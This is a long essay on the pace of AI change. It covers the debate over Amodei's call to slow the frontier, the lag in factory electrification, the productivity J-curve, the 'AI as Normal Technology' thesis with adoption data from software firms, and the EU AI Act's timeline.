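A delay would also give people longer to prepare without necessarily lowering the speed of change. If technology still moves ten times faster after the delay, people will still have the equivalent of 100 waking minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse also considered ways to slow the explosion, including mandatory tests before release. They suggested starting it earlier as one option, to spread the change over more years and lower its peak. By their reasoning, a delay could backfire if companies kept adding chips during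 it and then improved their software very quickly. Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress could prevent this, but only if they lasted beyond the first year or two.

### Is a year or two enough?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other AI leaders, including Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis, quickly backed the September essay, but the American president refused to slow down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Alberto notes that some readers saw it as marketing before Anthropic's planned share sale, while others thought it fell far short of what was needed.

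Ball focuses on who gets the information. She welcomes Amodei's admission that Anthropic chooses "what to include and omit" in its safety reports, but complains that he never says to whom he would explain his models. Outside evaluators would partly fix the selective reporting, but legislators would be no better prepared if the findings stayed inside the companies.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He also sets out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five and says Amodei regards them as a minimum.

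Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. He also thinks Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race too. Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has also pushed competitors to adopt better safety practices, and has given up revenue and part of its lead to do so. Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes happens but considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low.

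Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China would allow. He wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

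Their disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, companies in democratic countries might manage it without China. If it takes many years, Lifland's argument for an international deal is much stronger. But such a deal requires slow diplomacy, which would need to start well before the danger is obvious.

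## Factory electrification and the delay between invention and use

The extra year or two that Amodei wants is short compared with the unplanned delays in adopting some earlier technologies. American factories began to run machinery on electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. By 1899, motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines, and the big jump in productivity came only in the 1920s.

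In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and the electrification of homes and factories took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

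A technology's diffusion lag is the time between its invention and its wide, productive use. This lag can be long even when the technology's capability improves quickly, because it is a delay in adoption.

### One big motor, then many small ones

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned a steel shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to the machines. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines stood in rows beside the shaft because the belts had to reach them, even if workers then had to move materials back and forth across the building.

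*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers electrified their factories in stages. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work inside it went on as before.

Many factories then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs.

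The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the shafts had hung, stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others, and extend a building while production continued. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports probably overstate the typical gain, because they came from manufacturers who were pleased enough with electricity to talk about it at engineering meetings.

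Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the improvement came:

| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled, but hourly output rose by only 12%. In the following decade, hourly output rose by 72%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds the same acceleration in total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a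 few industries can't account for the change.

The link to unit drive is less certain than the figures make it look. Nobody collected full statistics on how factories distributed power, so Devine inferred the timing from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. Wages also rose sharply around 1920, which gave employers another reason to reorganize. David linked roughly half of the acceleration in productivity to the spread of motors. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that such studies attribute a quarter to a half of the decade's productivity growth to electrification.

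### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building full of line shafts had little reason to scrap it, and Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning its shafts with electric motors in 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around motors. An engineer called for a "complete re-design" in 1904, but a textbook from 1928 described only a trend towards building the motor into the machine.

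Factories also needed utilities that could sell them cheap electricity. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on power the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on power bought from utilities, which had by then built large steam turbines and long-distance lines.

Damron tests some of these explanations with records of individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron follows the same mills over time, because better-run mills may have electrified first, which could skew a simple comparison of electrified mills with the rest. Damron finds that mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that didn't.

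Many mills nevertheless delayed electrification. Corporate-owned mills were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, which suggests that some owners couldn't raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made electrification more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres. Ignorance of electricity's benefits is therefore at most part of the explanation, since an owner who understood them could still lack a loan or a power line.

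### General-purpose technologies and the investment they need

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and that most of the economy can use. In a 1995 definition that David and Wright quote, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg add that such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions". The electric motor made it worthwhile to invent new factory layouts and machine tools, which in turn made the motor more valuable.

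Economists call these additions complementary investments. They include training, new procedures and the time managers spend working out what to do, as well as equipment. These investments depend on one another. A toolmaker has little reason to design for motors until many factories have power, and a utility wants customers before it builds a power station.

David and Wright worry that economists have named so many general-purpose technologies that history may not have been long enough for them all. Calling AI one is a reason to look for complementary investments, but it doesn't show how long those investments will take.

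### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how these investments can distort productivity statistics. National accounts record a new computer as an investment, but they mostly miss the months that staff spend redesigning their work around it. During those months, the firm appears to produce less with the same inputs. Later, when the redesign pays off, the firm appears to produce more without any added inputs.

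Suppose a firm's workers and machines make 100 units of goods a year. For two years, the firm uses a tenth of those workers and machines to reorganize around a new technology. In the third year it returns them to production and makes 110 units.

| Year | Goods made | Reorganizing work, in units of goods given up | Measured productivity | Productivity with the reorganizing counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
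| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | About 106 |

The last figure is below 110 because the firm has put 20 units' worth of effort into an asset, its new way of working. If the asset has to earn 4 units a year to cover its wear and a normal return, the firm is using 104 units of inputs in the third year, and 110 divided by 104 is about 1.06. Statisticians who miss the asset would report that productivity fell 10% and then rose 22%, when it actually stayed the same and then rose 6%.

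Although the dip is a measurement error, customers still get 10 fewer units in each of the first two years, and nobody benefits from the reorganization until the third.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If firms that buy a dollar's worth of computers tend to gain much more than a dollar in market value, the researchers attribute part of the difference to the training and procedures that came with the computers. The method relies on investors judging that value correctly, so a share-price bubble could inflate the estimate. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level when the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software is counted. A revised abstract describes the corresponding effects for AI as "small but growing", though the data largely predate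 the chatbots of the 2020s.

A J-curve is hard to recognize before it turns upward, because weak productivity figures fit both a useful technology that firms are still learning to use and an expensive disappointment. If the firm in the example had botched its reorganization, its first two years would have looked the same. An AI forecaster who explains every weak figure by the J-curve should therefore give a date by which productivity should have risen.

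### An average lag of 45 years

Factory power in one country is a single case, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. The lag varied a great deal between technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster.

Later work that includes more recent technologies points the same way. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, including digital ones and sustainable energy, and puts the average lag at 41 years. The samples differ, so the four-year drop is weak evidence that lags have shortened. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that countries with little of a technology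 caught up with those that had more three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

In these studies, "adoption" means roughly a technology's arrival in a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates that date from how intensively people then use the technology. The American factory owners David wrote about had electric motors from the start but took about 40 years to use them well, so the delay he described came mostly after the technology arrived. The two figures are close only by coincidence.

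An AI chatbot that works on any phone can reach most countries almost as soon as its makers release it, so its arrival lag is close to zero. But a firm whose staff use it to tidy up their emails may still be like the mill with one big motor, using the new technology without reorganizing its work around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy for reasons like this.

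### Slow factories did not mean calm politics

Electrification is good evidence that organizations can delay a technology's benefits for decades, even when the technology works and the gains are large. At least for workplaces, it supports OpenAI's remark about inertia better than anything in OpenAI's statement. It doesn't support the idea that politics stays calm during the delay.

Between 1883 and 1929, Americans amended their constitution to allow a federal income tax, have voters elect senators directly, ban alcohol and give women the vote. They also fought in a world war, and most states adopted the workmen's compensation laws that Ogburn studied. Electric motors caused little of this. Politics has many other causes, so it can change a lot even while a technology spreads slowly.

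Political change also contributed to the productivity boom. David and Wright point out that utilities could build regional networks partly because they had largely escaped regulation by town governments. Congress closed off mass immigration from Europe in the early 1920s, after the war had already interrupted it, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Expensive labour made efficient factories more attractive. David and Wright conclude that a major technology will very likely need political adjustments before it can reach its full potential.

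Damron finds that electrified factories in North Carolina paid higher wages on average, but their best-paid workers gained most, and labour's share of output fell. Slow adoption spread such changes over a generation but did not prevent them.

The length of the delay also varies. Britain was late to build large power networks, and Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926. Most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. British factories could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out. David and Wright also warn against using electricity's adoption curve to predict the future of computers, because the pace depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

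### Could AI do the reorganizing itself?

AI might be able to redesign the office that uses it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. A system that met Amodei's definition of powerful AI could study how a firm works, plan a better arrangement, write the software and train the staff. Complementary investment would then get cheaper as the technology improved, and a delay of decades might shrink to a few years.

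In 1905 the utility Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because factories didn't automatically become more productive when they switched to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Utilities found it harder to sell such services to firms that already generated their own power than to firms putting up new buildings. Free expertise helped, but it didn't persuade many owners to write off equipment they had already paid for.

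The argument about AI therefore depends on planning and expertise being the main bottleneck. Suppose a hospital needs one year to design new procedures, one year to get them approved, and two more to replace equipment and retrain staff. If AI makes the design ten times faster and nothing else changes, the total falls from four years to just over three. To cut it to a few months, AI would also have to speed up the approval, equipment replacement and retraining.

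It also has to assume that the AI can find out how the work actually gets done, even though much of this has never been written down, and that managers will let it act on what it finds. Some of those managers would be approving the end of their own jobs. They would also need to trust the new arrangement, and checking it takes time if mistakes could injure a patient or lose a customer's money.

New firms can avoid many of these obstacles. A company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, just as a new factory in 1920 had no shafts to tear out. Software is also usually cheaper to discard than a building. But new firms still have to win customers, get licences and raise money, and they would transform the economy quickly only if they took much of the business of existing employers.

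If AI shortens the delay between its own invention and widespread use, one of the better reasons to expect a calm decade no longer holds. Factories moved from steam to unit drive slowly enough that a generation of workers could retire during the change. Workers whose employer reorganizes in a few months, or loses its business to a new competitor, would need government help much sooner.

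## AI as Normal Technology and the adoption record to 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can quickly reorganize the workplaces that use it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

Amodei and Altman describe fast technology in a society that changes more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models may keep improving quickly, but they think a technology helps or harms people only when somebody uses it, and that its use spreads about as fast as people and organizations can change. If so, AI's effects can't come much faster than society changes.

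AI can be a "normal" technology and still do harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that powerful technologies have usually had social effects that were hard to predict, and they give AI companions as a recent example. They expected 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but they won't describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures. Their thesis therefore gives no reason to expect calm politics. It is mainly about adoption, which institutions help slow down.

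### Four stages with separate limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage an example, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
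| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

A high score at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but sceptical commentary, repeats one of the original essay's examples, a tool that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

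Slow adoption can eventually slow invention as well, because engineers have to use some technologies in the real world to find their flaws. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of practice against itself to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to test each version on real roads to find out what was wrong with it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable AI to develop more like self-driving cars.

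Narayanan and Kapoor think one delay in adoption, the wait for access, has nearly vanished. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s waited for computers to get cheaper, and meanwhile tried it at work or at a friend's house. A company can now put a new AI capability in front of hundreds of millions of people at once, so they all have to decide immediately whether to use it. They think this is why AI adoption feels faster than it is.

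### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper justice

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan 2026) applies the framework to American law. Invention was quick. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practising lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Turning models into dependable legal products has been slower because firms have to adapt their procedures and train people to use the tools.

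Rules against practising law without a licence are another obstacle to adoption. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding isn't complicated. New York offers a tick-box form, but one box is for invoking "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and won a court order protecting them, but an appeals court overturned it. Anyone offering an AI tool to do the same could face the same legal risk, however good the tool is.

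Even if lawyers everywhere adopted AI, their clients might not pay less. Curl and colleagues distinguish the work lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. Suppose each side in a lawsuit pays for 100 hours of work, and AI doubles what a lawyer can do in an hour. If both sides respond by filing twice as much, each still pays for 100 hours, and neither is more likely to win.

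Curl and colleagues cite as a precedent the digitization of discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Better search could have made discovery cheaper, but there were also far more documents for lawyers to demand and to hide things among. Among Fortune 200 companies, average yearly litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is too thin to say what digitization caused. Their argument doesn't cover legal work with no opponent, such as planning an estate.

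The last bottleneck is human decision-making, because judges need time to read and clients need time to understand what they are signing. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that keeping humans in these roles is a value judgment, so this limit would disappear if courts or clients stopped caring whether humans made these decisions.

AI could overwhelm the courts long before clients benefit from cheaper justice. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving all funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would add at most 30% to their capacity.

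Institutions can also raise or lower the speed limit on adoption. Arizona and Utah both relaxed their rules on who may own businesses that provide legal services. The number of authorized businesses in Arizona grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025, but Utah's fell from 39 to 11 over the same period after the state's supreme court tightened the requirements.

### How many people use AI, and how much?

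Narayanan and Kapoor insist that having access to AI is different from using it productively. Most of the headline figures measure something in between.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The guide argues that these were mostly curious early adopters, and that a year later the figure had apparently only doubled. But in October 2025, less than three years after its launch, Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. That figure doesn't distinguish between someone who asks for one recipe and someone who works with ChatGPT all day. According to the guide, almost a year after ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. GPT-5, which switches to such models automatically, then sharply increased their use.

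Hours of use are a better measure of adoption than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. AI seems to have spread faster than personal computers, which had reached 20% of adults three years after going on sale, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot and its owner may have spent more time using it. The AI figures are more than two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

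The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, and that change in wording alone raised the share from about 10% to about 18%, so joining the two series would show a false surge. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. The figure doesn't show how much each firm uses AI, because the Bureau counts a firm that uses AI only to draft emails the same as one that has rebuilt itself around AI. It also doesn't show what share of workers use AI, because most American firms are small.

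McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring adaptation. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the J-curve, in which firms bear the costs of reorganizing before they see the gains, but it would also fit if agents don't help much. The profit question also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company whose gains tripled would still count once. The answers come from managers, who may call a project "scaling" when it has barely begun, and McKinsey sells advice about AI.

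### A company told to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company as it tried to reorganize. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests (bundles of code changes that developers submit for approval). The company paid for AI tools without limits, so the researchers think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

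The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased pull requests per developer by 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain could have been due to chance. The researchers think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

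Adopting the tools directly raised output by about 12%, and most of the gain came later, as developers used them more. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by about 12% in older ones, where the result wasn't statistically significant. Old code seems to have been an obstacle, much as old factory buildings were for electric motors, though the newer code also used more modern technology.

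Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mainly by letting AI review the work. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also approved changes without comment more often.

A commercial firm gave up much of its human checking within months, and it hasn't obviously suffered, since developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that market forces will keep humans in control because poorly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But the share of changes undone is a crude measure of quality, and it would miss code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The number of pull requests also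 doesn't show whether the extra code was worth anything to customers.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effects of AI tools from writing code to releasing software. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. It covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, the gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product.

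| What they counted | Amount after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. That is low, meaning that extra code is of little use without extra human work on it. If code (A) and human effort (H) matter equally, the formula for a single step is:

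output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this example, code, human effort and output all start at 1. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.21. With unlimited code, output rises only to 1.26. The example assumes equal weights, and real software goes through several such steps, but output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is below 1 and some human effort remains necessary.

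The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, though it changed little in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. Either the extra apps are poor or customers take time to find the good ones, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where a lot of the benefit could be, and the researchers didn't assign the tools at random.

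*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a smaller figure, using data on 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised code contributions by 3.6%. The study measures contributions, not releases, but here too AI's share of the code written is much larger than its effect on output.

### AI's share of AI research

AI developers report much larger changes in their own work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still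 setting the priorities.

The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The companies have the best data, since outsiders can't see most of the work, but they also benefit from impressive results. Anthropic's 80% is also a share of code, and Demirer and colleagues' study found that increases in code led to much smaller increases in finished products. METR's outside assessment put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate. This is better evidence of a speedup in research, although Anthropic's redactions make it hard to check.

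*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI code from 224 organizations, rather than relying on companies' own reports, and finds traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, because the 17% is a minimum that misses the many AI-written changes that leave no trace, and Anthropic's private code could be very different.

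Research also requires judgement about what is worth finding out. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list this work among their team's research as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The study covers only two cases, and the team's leaders have a thesis to defend, so it is best treated as an early check on the companies' claims.

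### Has AI simply not crossed the threshold yet?

People who expect fast change can reasonably reply that all the adoption data so far comes from AI that needs supervision, so firms' slow progress shows how hard it is to fit an unreliable tool into human work. Once AI can do a whole job unaided, employers could hire it much as they would hire a person, without redesigning anything. *Lab vs. Life* adds that cautious organizations might not determine how fast AI is adopted, because nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries could outcompete them.

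In Demirer and colleagues' model, the ceiling of 1.26 exists only because a human must still do part of the work. If AI could also do the reviewing and releasing, the ceiling would disappear, and estimates from 2022 to 2026 would be a poor guide to what came next. Mowshowitz, writing in *AI #195* in November 2026, thinks AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds, "We also might not." *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

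Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They accept that AI has to reach certain levels of ability before it can transform a field, but say those levels won't always be enough. Better model design alone can't remove some obstacles. Upsolve's volunteers, for instance, lost their court protection for reasons unrelated to their competence, and American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

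This answer works well for regulated professions and poorly for software, where a company can drop a human check whenever it likes. But software hasn't yet shown the jump that a threshold would produce either. He and colleagues looked for a rise in output after each major model release, including two that programmers widely considered big advances. They couldn't isolate one, because a made-up release date in a month with no launch showed just as large an effect. Their data can't rule out a threshold that hasn't been reached yet.

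Narayanan has also made his claim more conditional. In 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls him saying he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A test like that makes his position easier to refute than Altman's remarks about families and lakes. His timescale of "decades", which he repeated in a 2026 interview with Mounk (*Arvind Narayanan on Why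 AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*), is much harder to check soon.

### Which stages have sped up?

Invention has sped up by the available measurements, and AI companies now release new methods to the public as products very quickly. Individuals are also quick to try them. The evidence for deeper use outside programming is mixed, and much of it is old. The guide cites a medical survey in which most doctors used AI, but only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

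Adaptation has sped up in at least one company. The one He and colleagues studied changed how it writes and checks code in under a year, whereas American factories took about four decades to use electric motors well. Its product was already digital, its staff already knew how to program, and it didn't need anyone's permission. Few hospitals or courts have these advantages. In the wider economy, the share of firms reporting higher or lower profits in McKinsey's survey is flat, and so is the use of new apps. Neither suggests that adaptation has sped up much.

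When one stage of work gets faster and the next doesn't, the people at the next stage come under pressure. In a survey of 239 developers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers can hand some of that work to another AI, as the software company did. A judge facing three times as many lawsuits can't do that unless legislatures and higher courts first decide what courts are for.

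## The EU AI Act and the pacing problem

The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislatures can take to decide questions like these. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as helping police predict whether someone will reoffend. It also regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the last major rules will apply from August 2028.

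### Why law might fall behind

In his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, Larry Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Amodei makes much the same complaint when he compares Congress to Treebeard, but Downes largely welcomed the gap. According to the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, most scholars in the field see the gap as a problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the term "pacing problem" in the subtitle of a volume they edited in 2011, and Marchant's *Conclusion* (2011) discusses how to address it.

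Downes's rule describes a gap without explaining it. The blog suggests three causes: inventors keep combining existing technologies into new ones, people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and governments have become too dysfunctional to adapt. Only the last is about why institutions are slow, and the dysfunction would itself need explaining.

David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is so embedded in the economy that controlling it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking wouldn't remove this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators would still have to know what to put in the law.

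### From proposal to enforcement

An EU law like the AI Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Council of the EU's *Timeline*, European Sources Online and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the dates of the main steps.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
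| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | 594 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 784 |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 962 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 1,198 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 1,564 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 1,929 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems | 2,416 |
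| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI inside regulated products | 2,660 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position on the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft covered AI systems built for specific purposes and didn't define general-purpose AI. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg writes that this omission caused problems in the last weeks of negotiations, when companies lobbied to keep their models out of the law. They failed. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the changes the Council and Parliament made to the draft.

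The new chapter's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The Commission then moved fairly quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is still within a month. Some requests concerned the safety and security of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent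 safety incidents. A request for information is only an early step and doesn't show that a company has changed anything.

### What 5.8 doublings can and can't show

METR estimates that, over the long run, the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every 207 days. The Act entered into force 1,198 days after it was proposed, enough time for about 5.8 doublings (1,198 ÷ 207). That is roughly a 55-fold increase, enough to go from one-minute tasks to tasks of almost an hour.

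In the two years between the Act's entry into force and enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models, there is time for another 3.5 doublings, or about a 12-fold increase. At the faster rate of tenfold a year that METR's figures implied by early 2026, the increase would be a hundredfold.

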